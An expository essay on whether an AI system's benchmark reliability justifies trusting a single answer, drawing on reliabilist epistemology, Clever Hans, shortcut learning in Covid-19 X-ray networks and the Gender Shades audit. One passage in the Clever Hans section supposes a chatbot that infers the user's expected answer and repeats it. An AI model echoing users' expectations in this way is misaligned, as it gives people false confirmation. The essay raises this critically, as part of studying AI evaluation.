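# Can the reliability of an AI system justify trusting one particular answer?

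## Reliability, luck and understanding: the ideas the question needs

Process reliabilism is a theory in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and belief. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if nobody understands how the process works. Philosophers developed the theory from the 1970s onwards with human faculties such as sight and memory in mind, but people now form many beliefs by asking artificial intelligence (AI) systems questions. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and use them to write replies.

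Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. Suppose she cannot check it before she has to act. Her only evidence for it is the model's score of 95% on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for medical diagnosis. Does the model's general reliability justify her in believing this particular diagnosis?

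### Justification without understanding

The standard form of the theory comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. His *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gives counterexamples to older proposals that ignore the cause of a belief. In one, a man believes a very complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. He could not have been wrong about it, since a mathematical truth cannot be false, but his belief is still unjustified. Goldman concluded that justification depends on how a belief comes about. People regard beliefs as justified when they come from processes that usually lead to truth, such as perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection, and as unjustified when they come from processes that often lead to error, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation.

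Goldman's first principle from this contrast is that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable cognitive process. He set no exact threshold for "reliable", arguing that the ordinary idea of justification has none. But he did not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. A wrong diagnosis does not by itself show that the doctor was wrong to believe it. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who has a good look at a mountain goat 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one in the distance, because hasty looks from far away produce false beliefs more often.

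Reasoning needs a separate condition, since even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman required only that reasoning mostly yield true beliefs when it starts from true ones, and that the starting beliefs themselves be justified. The same allowance seems fair for an AI system, so a wrong diagnosis should not count against the model if it resulted from the doctor entering the wrong blood pressure.

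None of this requires the believer to understand the process or be able to state a justification. A person may forget the compelling evidence they once had for a belief and keep the belief by memory alone. On Goldman's account, the belief is still justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts that David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, had already compared beliefs to thermometer readings in 1973. A thermometer understands nothing about heat, but people can learn the temperature from it because laws of nature tie the reading to the temperature. Armstrong's account doesn't require understanding either, but it is stricter than Goldman's because it is an account of knowledge and requires natural law to guarantee that the belief is true.

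Goldman's principle does not automatically extend to the doctor. He counted only events inside the believer's own nervous system as parts of the process, though with some hesitation, and the AI model is outside hers. Later reliabilists have relaxed this restriction. Sanford Goldberg argues that when one person believes another's word, the justification depends partly on how reliably the speaker came to the belief. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a version of reliabilism for computers, called computational reliabilism. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), it holds that a reliable computational process gives its user defeasible reasons (reasons that further evidence can cancel) to use its outputs in deliberation and action. This claim is more cautious than Goldman's principle and suits the doctor better.

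Other philosophers, known as internalists, deny that reliability is enough. They hold that a person must have access to the grounds of a belief, and *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends this standard for the age of chatbots. The best-known internalist example comes from Laurence BonJour (1980). A man called Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he, or anyone, has such a power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the US president is in New York. BonJour judged this belief irrational despite its reliable source. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, is inclined to attribute the irrationality to counterevidence, which philosophers call a defeater. An adult with such a gift would have noticed signs of it by now, so the lack of signs counts against the belief.

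The doctor is better placed than Norman because she knows the model's score. An internalist can treat the score as her reason for trusting the answer, and a reliabilist can treat it as evidence that the process is reliable. Both still have to explain how a score over many patients bears on this patient.

### General and local reliability

A success rate is always a rate over some set of cases, called its range of evaluation. General reliability, which philosophers often call global reliability, is a process's rate of true results over all or most of its uses. Local reliability is the rate over cases close to the one in hand. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that nine out of ten cases in the doctor's benchmark are routine, and that the model gets 99% of the routine cases and 60% of the unusual ones right. Its overall score is about 95%, but the doctor turned to the model because her case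 was unusual, so the figure that matters to her is nearer 60%.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, treats the same problem with the methods of software engineering. In the simplest setting, where a program always gives the same response to the same request, the probability of failure is a weighted sum:

probability of failure = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next request is x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. The program determines F and the user determines P, so two people with the same program can face very different risks. A benchmark score is also a sum of this kind, but someone other than the user chose its P. In one evaluation Zhao cites, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so the reliability the evaluators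 inferred depended heavily on the mix of questions they assumed.

Local reliability is reliability in cases close to the one at hand, but writers use "local" for two different things. Sometimes the close cases are similar inputs, such as the same question in other words or the same image with a few pixels changed. Zhao uses the term "local probabilistic robustness" for how often a system does what is required across the different forms in which its users actually make the same request. Zhao reports an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of a prompt, but not its meaning, moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points. That is a small model from 2023, so we can't infer the size of the effect in current models, but the experiment shows that success with one wording may not carry over to another.

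In the other use of the word, the close cases are ways the world could easily have been different. This is called safety. A belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard each developed a version of this condition, mostly as a requirement for knowledge.

The standard illustration comes from Goldman (1976), *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, and predates the term. Henry is driving through the countryside, naming things for his son. He has excellent eyesight, sees a barn in full view, and identifies it correctly. Most people would say that he knows it is a barn. Goldman then adds that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has just arrived and has not seen one yet, but if a facade had stood in the barn's place, he would have taken it for a barn.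 Told this, most people no longer say that he knows, although nothing about Henry, his eyes or the barn has changed. Henry may be extremely reliable over all the barns he sees in his lifetime, but he is not reliable in this district.

Success over similar inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Suppose a model's training data end shortly before a city's mayoral election, and someone asks it after the election who the mayor is. It gives the same name however the person words the question, and the name is right because the mayor has just been re-elected by a handful of votes. The model succeeds on every rewording, yet its answer could easily have been false. Now suppose a model answers a question well in one format and badly in every other, but is part of a product that always uses that format. It would fail if the question were reworded, but the product's users get answers that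 could not easily have been false.

A true mathematical claim such as Nelson's theorem could not have been false under any circumstances, so the belief passes the safety test as worded above. For mathematical questions, it is more useful to ask whether the same way of reaching an answer could easily have produced a different, false one, as Nelson's confused reasoning could have.

Goldman did not settle how near a possibility has to be to count. Facades in Henry's district clearly matter, but Goldman asked whether a facade in Sweden would matter too, or one that stood there long ago. He was inclined to think that the meaning of the word "know" does not determine this. Anyone who appeals to nearby possibilities to assess an AI answer faces the same vagueness.

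### Justified belief and knowledge

Goldman observed that Henry's justification is the same with and without the facades, but Henry loses knowledge when they appear. To count as knowledge, a belief must be true, and most philosophers add that it must not be true by luck. A justified belief can still be false, or true only by luck. The doctor's question is primarily whether she is justified in believing the diagnosis, given the information she has. Whether she would then know what is wrong with her patient is a harder question, because she could justifiably believe a true diagnosis and still not know.

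Luck takes more than one form. Someone who believes for no good reason that the number of stars is even, and happens to be right, has a lucky answer, meaning a true answer whose truth is not explained by anything that makes the process track the truth. Henry, by contrast, has working eyes, and the barn in front of him causes his belief. He is lucky in where he happened to look. An AI answer can be lucky like the guess about the stars, in which case the user has a poor source. It can also be lucky like Henry's belief, when a good source is used in surroundings that could easily mislead it.

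### The maple tree and the generality problem

Asking for the reliability of "the process" behind a belief assumes that there is only one. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine a woman called Smith who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree close by, and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Her belief is clearly justified. Light reached her eyes, signals passed through her brain, and the belief formed. This chain of events is a process token, which happened once and so has no success rate. Only a process type, a kind of process that can be repeated, has a success rate, and Smith's token belongs to countless types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, recognising maples by the shape of their leaves is more so, and classifying trees behind solid obstructions is hardly reliable at all, yet Smith did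 all three, since window glass is solid. Beddor adds vision on a Tuesday afternoon and vision while wearing clean Converse shoes.

The generality problem is the question of which of these types has to be reliable for Smith's belief to be justified. Until reliabilists answer it, their theory cannot determine whether any particular belief is justified. Goldman had already noticed the difficulty in 1979. A type narrowed to a single instance is perfectly reliable if that one belief is true and perfectly unreliable if it is false, so calling the type reliable only means that the belief is true. Reliabilists have since proposed several ways of choosing the type, though Conee and Feldman thought the prospects "worse than bleak".

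Language models make the choice even harder because so many things shape an answer. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) lists the training text and its filtering, later training on human feedback, documents the system retrieves, tools, the prompt, and the institution that uses the result. Each allows a different description of the process. The doctor's diagnosis can be classed as an output of this model, an answer to a medical question, or a diagnosis of an unusual illness from a long prompt with web search switched off. Each type has its own success rate, and the 95% figure is the rate for only one of them.

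Queloz and Beckmann add a complication specific to people who need the answer. The doctor would like to know how the model has done on relevantly similar cases, but which cases are relevantly similar depends on what causes the patient's illness, and that is what she is asking the model to find out. The argument is good but limited, because she can still group past cases by what she can observe beforehand, such as age, symptoms and test results, although this grouping is rougher than one based on the cause.

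### Three ways of not understanding a question

People who distrust an AI answer often say that the system does not understand the question. This can mean at least three things, which have different consequences for reliability.

The broadest is that the system understands nothing at all. The classic argument for this is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese notes with other Chinese notes. The replies may look fluent from outside, but the person understands none of them. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the idea to language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable between two stranded people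 and learns which signals tend to follow others. They argue that a system that learns only from the form of language can never learn meaning, whatever its size.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out this line of argument, describes the field as "deeply divided" over it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both the claim that the models think like humans and the claim that they understand nothing, and argues that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains. A reliabilist can leave the dispute open. If Armstrong's thermometer can be a good source without understanding anything, then a complete lack of understanding does not by itself make a source bad, and it does not show which answers will be wrong.

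A more specific complaint is that the system answers from irrelevant cues. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative, which it did reliably. But in the training data certain actors' names went together with good or bad reviews, and parts of the network used the name to settle the verdict before the model had processed the whole review. When the researchers swapped in an actor associated with the opposite sentiment, the verdict often flipped. The model was giving pattern-matched answers, which rest on surface resemblance to earlier examples and are likely to fail when that resemblance is misleading. This kind of failure to understand does predict errors and where they will occur. A person who learns of the shortcut has a defeater for the verdict on any review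 that names one of those actors, even if the verdict happens to be right.

The complaint can also be that the question lies outside what the system was trained to handle. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on the turns that taxis take through Manhattan. The turns it proposed were nearly always legal. When the researchers forced the taxi away from its destination at three quarters of the turns, performance fell sharply, and they concluded that the model was far from having learned the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from the model's internal activity, as Queloz and Beckmann report. The fault was in the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position on the map. It failed on forced detours and on trips twice as long as those in training, but it worked on trips like those in training, so the fault was no reason to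 distrust the model on an ordinary trip.

### Understanding as a sign of how far reliability extends

Queloz and Beckmann do not think a track record can settle the doctor's question. A model can score 95% while relying heavily on shortcuts, so she needs something that carries over from the old cases to the new one. Queloz and Beckmann look for it in the process inside the model. In one of their examples, which is close to the doctor's situation, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and the researchers asked which further symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that the symptoms had activated a representation of preeclampsia,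 a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, and that this representation had activated the suggestion. When they suppressed it, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis.

So the model had gone from symptoms to disease to further symptoms, much as a doctor would. Queloz and Beckmann conclude only that the finding supports trust in this type of diagnosis in this type of case. They hold that saying a model understands something is making a claim about its internal organisation. If the claim is true, it gives some warrant (whatever makes it proper to believe something) for relying on the model's outputs within a stated scope. They also argue that anyone who tries to separate trustworthy from untrustworthy outputs will end up using the concept of understanding under another name.

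A reliabilist can accept nearly all of this and explain it differently. The preeclampsia finding is valuable because it indicates that the model will also get other cases right when the same route from symptoms to disease controls the answer, and the actor-name finding is valuable because it indicates where the model will stop succeeding. On this view, understanding matters only as a sign of how far reliability extends. It helps determine the range of cases over which to evaluate the model, which the score alone does not specify. Once we know that range and the model's success rate over it, understanding adds nothing further.

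Either of two kinds of system would refute the thesis. One is a system that is reliable over the right range, but whose answers are unfit to believe solely because it does not understand them. The other is a system whose understanding of a subject justifies trusting an answer even though its success rate on such questions is poor.

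## Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic

In 1904, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions in a Berlin courtyard. He seems at first to be a reliable source that nobody should have believed, because he did not understand the questions. The fullest account is *Clever Hans* (1911) by Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who worked out how the horse got the answers right.

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had taught him for four years using wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Hans gave numbers by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. When asked what number leaves 3 after 9 is taken away, he tapped 12. He also gave the date, the time and the factors of 28. Von Osten had also assigned numbers to letters, musical notes and playing cards, so Hans could spell words and name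 notes by tapping. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

Many people suspected a trick, but von Osten charged no fee, and Hans also answered other people when his owner was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to find out whether anyone was signalling to the horse. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands while the circus manager watched him as a whole. They found no tricks and ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". The commission left open whether Hans could think, though many newspaper readers concluded that it believed he could. It recommended a proper investigation, which Stumpf began in October with Pfungst running the experiments.

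### Who knew the answer, and whom the horse could see

Pfungst started by asking Hans questions that nobody present could answer. He showed Hans a number on a card that no person could see, and Hans had to tap the number. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner had seen the card, to rule out fatigue or unwillingness as the cause of the failures. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

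| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a counting frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst attributed the few successes in the right-hand column to chance. Hans could not read, add or even count, so he must have been getting the answers from people.

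To find out how, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. In earlier trials with smaller blinders, Hans strained to see round them, and often nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He was right in 24% of those trials when he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 72% of the doubtful ones. Von Osten had counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight, so Hans seemed to be right about half the time without seeing the questioner, and it looked as if he did not need to see.

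Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the cue. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number von Osten expected, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst had been doing it too, and once he knew, he could make Hans tap any number he chose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times.

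Pfungst then played the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn thought of a number. When his taps reached the number, all but two of the people made the same kind of movement, usually of less than a millimetre.

### What the taps were evidence of

Suppose Hans is asked to add 2/5 and 1/2 while von Osten, who knows the answer, stands in plain view. Hans taps 9 and then 10, and a spectator who is bad at fractions comes to believe that the sum is 9/10. Hans was right about nine times in ten under those conditions, so he was locally reliable, and a simple reliabilist must call the spectator's belief justified.

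This is correct, though it sounds absurd. In those conditions Hans registered what the questioner thought, much as Armstrong's thermometer registers temperature, and his questioner von Osten could add fractions. The spectator is wrong about where the answer comes from and has no good reason to think that horses can add, but has learned the sum from a source that usually gets sums right. So Hans does not show that a reliable system's answers are unfit to believe merely because the system does not understand them.

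The questioner gains much less from Hans's answer. If von Osten works out a sum, asks Hans, and takes the taps as confirmation, he counts his own opinion twice. The taps are nearly always correct, but they would have matched his answer even if it had been wrong. Von Osten once had the wrong day of the week in mind, and Hans tapped that day. After someone corrected von Osten, he asked again and Hans tapped the right one. If a chatbot inferred the user's expected answer from the wording of a question and repeated it, the confirmation would be just as worthless, however often the chatbot was right with well-informed users.

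Hans's general reliability was high only because almost everyone who questioned him already knew the answer. His record was therefore most misleading when nobody present knew the answer, which is when people would most need his help. Anyone who relied on that record to learn the number on a hidden card would have expected him to be right over 90% of the time, when the true rate was 8%.

People around Hans had noticed that he did badly when the questioner did not know the answer. This gave visitors some reason to doubt that he was doing arithmetic, but the people around him treated it as another sign of intelligence. They said the sensitive animal could tell that the questioner was ignorant, lost respect for them and began to play about.

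Pfungst's results also help with the generality problem. We could class Hans's taps as answers about fractions, answers given at noon or answers to a man in a slouch hat, but Pfungst could vary one feature at a time and see which ones changed the success rate. The rate depended heavily on whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see him. Hans did just as well however loudly the question was asked, and even when nobody spoke it. This does not solve the problem in general, but it shows that "answers to a visible person who knows the answer" describes the process far better than "answers by Hans".

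The answers that won Hans the most believers were right by luck. On 8 September 1904 Count zu Castell, a member of the commission, asked Hans the date, believing it was the 7th. Hans tapped eight times. He seemed to know better than his questioner, which suggested that he could not have been copying him. Pfungst found only seven records of such cases and thought that observers had greatly overestimated their number. He explained them by saying that the questioner had not been concentrating and had moved a tap or two late, which happened to cancel the mistake. He called this explanation very probable for the date and certain for two cases of his own. Hans's answer was correct, but nothing in the process that produced it depended on the actual date.

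### Someone always knows the answers to a test

Somebody has to know the answers to mark a test, so test questions differ from those asked by a person who needs the answer and has no other way to get it. This difference mattered for Hans because he rarely answered correctly unless someone present knew the answer. Developers test AI systems on questions with known answers, and people then use them on questions without, so these systems could also do well in tests and fail in use.

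An AI system can do what Hans did only if the known answer can reach it. The answer might be in the training text, or the wording of the question might give it away. In medicine, a doctor who has already examined the patient may have left a trace of the diagnosis. *UniMod* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks for glaucoma, an eye disease, using photographs of the eye and clinical notes. If the notes contain the words "suspected glaucoma", the model can score well by relying on the doctor's suspicion and ignoring the photograph. It then fails on patients whose notes are missing or unclear.

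This objection to test scores fails if the answer cannot reach the system. The answer only needs to stay unknown until the system has responded. Pfungst made sure nobody knew the number on the card while Hans was tapping, and looked at it afterwards. A hospital can do the same by recording a model's diagnosis before the biopsy result comes back.

This precaution leaves a milder problem. Somebody has already managed to answer the questions with known answers, so they are probably easier, on average, than the ones people bring to an AI system because they are stuck. That is a reason to expect a lower success rate on the harder questions, but not a collapse like Hans's.

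### Chest X-rays and Covid-19

A close modern counterpart comes from the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many research groups trained neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such networks were detecting. They suspected shortcut learning, in which a model learns to use a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data instead of the one its makers intended.

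The way the groups had collected their images made this likely. X-rays of Covid-19 patients were scarce, so researchers took them from one place and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, using 408 Covid-19 X-rays that a public collection had gathered from scientific articles and websites, and more than 112,000 X-rays without Covid-19 from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as in labelling, cropping or how patients stood, would perfectly separate the Covid-19 X-rays from the others. The team also assembled a second, seemingly safer dataset in which both kinds of X-ray came from the Valencia region of Spain.

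Each network was trained on one of two datasets and tested in two ways. The internal test used new images from the same sources, and the external test used images from the other dataset. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on the internal test but lost half of their predictive performance on the external one. Networks trained on the second dataset, the Spanish images, also did well internally and badly externally, so taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem.

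A drop like this could also occur if the networks were too complex, but simpler ones showed the same gap. Another possible cause was that the Spanish patients, identified by laboratory tests, often had no visible signs of disease in their lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted as positive only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19, and the gap remained.

To find the shortcuts, the researchers first made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the small letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to show left and right. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to redraw X-rays of patients without Covid-19 to look like those of patients with it, and vice versa. This network altered the lungs,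 as it should if they show real signs of disease, but it also frequently added or removed letters and arrows.

These methods showed which cues a network might be using. To test one cue directly, DeGrave and colleagues took an X-ray of a patient with Covid-19 and one of a patient without it, and swapped only the letters between the two images. In the pair whose results they report, the swap multiplied the network's odds of Covid-19 for the healthy patient by about a million and divided the sick patient's odds by nearly 300. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which almost never had as large an effect.

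The arrows are especially similar to von Osten's head movements because both came from someone who already knew the answer. An arrow on a published X-ray points out a finding to other doctors, and a new patient's X-ray doesn't have one.

Testing at a new hospital is the usual way to catch shortcuts, but it can miss them. Hans's success with strangers while von Osten was away persuaded many people that there was no signal. But nearly everybody makes the same movement, so his success showed only that the signal did not depend on von Osten. Similarly, patients with and without Covid-19 were positioned differently in both of the datasets that DeGrave and colleagues used, so a network could use position as a shortcut and still pass the external test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

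The faulty systems probably did little harm. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News, in *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*, that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors had laboratory tests for Covid-19. At least one such system reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Shortcuts in newer models

The Covid-19 networks were small image classifiers, some trained on only a few hundred X-rays of the disease. The multimodal models that now answer medical questions from text and images are far more capable, but researchers still find shortcuts in them. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of multiple-choice questions, each of which came with a medical image. Across 13 configurations of open models, average accuracy was 62.6% with everything supplied, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7%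 with only the answer options.

The middle figure is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it looks, because a written case history is proper medical evidence and a good doctor could also answer many of these questions without the picture. It does mean that the full score is a poor measure of how well a model reads images. Edited questions provide better evidence of shortcuts. In 306 questions the correct option was longer or more specific than the others, presumably because its writer knew it had to be exactly right. Wang and colleagues had the options reworded to remove this difference without changing the medical content or the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the models chose the reworded wrong options more often, but not the wrong options left unchanged. The rewording may also have made those options more plausible, so length might not explain the whole fall.

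These effects are real but much smaller than Hans's drop from 98% to 8%, and they come from questions the researchers picked for containing a suspicious cue. Most of the models' correct answers did not depend on that cue. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that models never use the images.

Other tests change only the image. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds a sign of disease to an existing chest X-ray without changing its other features, and reports indications that leading diagnostic models may rely on shortcuts. Some models outline whatever organ or abnormality the user names. According to *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), such models often still drew an outline when researchers edited the named object out of the image.

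Better data can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs built to check whether sharpness or contrast alone separates Covid-19 X-rays from the rest. One of these was enough in a popular dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but neither was in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts that nobody tested for.

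### Changing the cue and keeping the question

Hans's success rate of 98% would have been the same if he had been able to read. Changing who had seen the card, while keeping the card the same, showed whether he was reading it or relying on a cue. Similarly, swapping the letters on an X-ray distinguished a network that detects disease from one that detects where the image came from. If the answer changes when the question has not, the process depends on the cue, and no number of further correct answers with the cue in place could have revealed that.

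A tester has to change whatever might be producing the right answers. Von Osten liked to ask "2 times 2 is 5, is it not?", and his admirers were impressed that Hans still tapped 4. But von Osten had changed only the words. He was still thinking of 4, so he gave the same cue as before, and Hans's answer did not show whether the horse could multiply.

It also helps to suspect the right cue, but this is hard. The commission looked for the signals that animal trainers use, and Stumpf expected some kind of faint whispering. Pfungst didn't have to guess the cue at first, because he could block one of the horse's senses entirely and see whether it still answered correctly. Similar experiments on AI models alter the details of mathematics problems, and some researchers look for the cue inside the network.

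This kind of test, unlike a benchmark score, can be applied to one particular answer. A doctor who doubts a model's reading of her patient's X-ray can cover the letters in the corner and run the model again. If the reading changes, she has a reason not to trust it, however accurate the model is overall. If it stays the same, she has ruled out one shortcut for this patient, though the model may be using another.

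## A face classifier that works for some faces

An AI system can have a high overall success rate but a much lower one for some kinds of input, even when no cue gives the answer away. In 2017, for example, some commercial programs judged from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. They were almost always right for some groups of people but wrong about a third of the time for others.

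### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Most people in existing collections of test photographs had light skin, which made it hard to compare groups. In one, only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. The researchers therefore gathered the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale, and the researchers treated the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They labelled each person as a man or a woman based on name, title and appearance.

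The table gives the share of people in each group whom the programs classified correctly in April and May 2017. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Program | Everyone | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 79.2% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 65.5% |
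| IBM | 87.9% | 99.7% | 92.9% | 88.0% | 65.3% |

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. The pattern was the same in South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru checked South Africa separately because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, which might have explained the overall result. Microsoft's program misclassified only darker-skinned women in the South African group, taking 23.8% of them for men.

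Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. Darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the programs' training data. Nobody outside the three companies could check, because none of them described its training data.

These figures are history. They describe products of 2017 and give no error rate for any program on sale today.

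### Which figure applies to one photograph?

Suppose a program correctly classifies 99% of lighter-skinned men and 65% of darker-skinned women, and someone tests it on 700 of these men and 300 of these women. It gets 693 men and 195 women right, or 888 out of 1,000. The overall accuracy is therefore 88.8%, which is not the program's accuracy for either group. The overall figure also depends on the mix of people tested, so the same program would score 95.6% on 900 men and 100 women.

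The real programs show the same effect. IBM's program scored 87.9% on the parliamentary portraits. With the same accuracy in each group, it would have scored about 95% on the older collection, where only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women.

IBM's program classified 65.3% of darker-skinned women correctly, but a user can apply that figure only if she already knows that the photograph shows a woman, and then she doesn't need the program. Suppose she cannot see the photograph, and knows only that the person has darker skin and that the program answered "man". The test included about 271 darker-skinned women, 94 of whom the program classified as men, and about 318 darker-skinned men, 280 of whom it classified as men. Of the 374 darker-skinned people it classified as men, 280 were men, so the answer "man" was right 75% of the time. For lighter-skinned people, the same answer was right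 95% of the time.

So this user could class the answer as an output of IBM's program (88% right), an output for a darker-skinned person (78%), or the answer "man" for a darker-skinned person (75%). This is the generality problem from the maple tree example, but here the types have measured success rates. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing among the types.

### Splitting the type by everything that matters

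James Beebe proposed a statistical rule in 2004. It has two steps, which Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, set out in detail. Beebe begins with process types whose members all solve the same problem by the same procedure, using the same basic mental capacities. He then splits such a type by every factor that makes a statistical difference to success. A factor F makes a difference to a type T if

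P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T)

The splitting stops when no remaining factor makes a difference. The relevant type is the broadest one that contains the process token and needs no further splitting.

At first this rule seems to suit the face classifiers well. It separates darker from lighter faces because skin type affects the classifiers' success, and it ignores the day of the week, which presumably doesn't.

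But Dutant and Olsson proved that the rule keeps splitting types until each is perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable, which is further than Beebe wanted. Any type that has produced both true and false beliefs can be divided by the factor "produced a true belief". The success rate with that factor is 100%, so the factor makes a difference and the rule must split the type. A correct answer from IBM's program would then come from a perfectly reliable process, and its mistake on the next photograph from a perfectly unreliable one. A process would count as reliable whenever its answer was true, so every lucky guess would be justified.

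Ignoring small differences does not help, because separating the true beliefs from the false ones always makes a large difference. If the original success rate was 80%, the rate among the false beliefs is zero, which is 80 points lower. A more promising fix is to forbid factors that mention the outcome, as the philosopher Wesley Salmon did for a similar problem about probability. That excludes "produced a true belief", but factors that don't mention the outcome can still separate the true beliefs from the false ones.

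In an example from Jack Lyons, someone multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them, which gives the right answer only for 2 times 2. The method is right for one in 100 pairs of numbers from 1 to 10, one in nine pairs from 1 to 3, and every time if both numbers must be 2. Narrowing the type makes an absurd method perfectly reliable, even though none of these descriptions refers to whether the answers are true.

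The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Samuel Kampa's (2018) later version of Beebe's rule, which aims to answer Dutant and Olsson's objection. Any such rule needs some limit on splitting besides the success rates. Buolamwini and Gebru had such a limit because they chose skin type and gender before they knew the results and had at least 270 people in each group.

### Describing the process from the user's side

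Lyons's own solution (2019) also classifies processes by their procedure, but it splits types only by factors that change how the mind does its work, which he calls parameters. Dim light is a parameter because it affects the speed and accuracy of vision in a regular way. Whether the resulting belief is true is not a parameter, so the collapse does not occur.

Juan Comesaña (2006) classifies a process by the belief and the evidence it is based on. On this view, Smith's process is something like "believing that there is a maple tree nearby because of this visual experience". Comesaña adds that every theory of justification must explain what basing a belief on evidence is, so reliabilists may use that notion too.

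A third approach is to ask how ordinary people describe the process. Olsson's *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (2016) suggested an experiment in which one group judges whether people in short films are justified in their beliefs, and another judges whether they formed those beliefs reliably. If the generality problem were as serious as critics think, members of the second group should disagree with each other. Martin Jönsson (2013) ran experiments of this kind. People largely chose the same verbs to describe how a character had reached a belief, and their estimates of reliability correlated with their judgements of justification.

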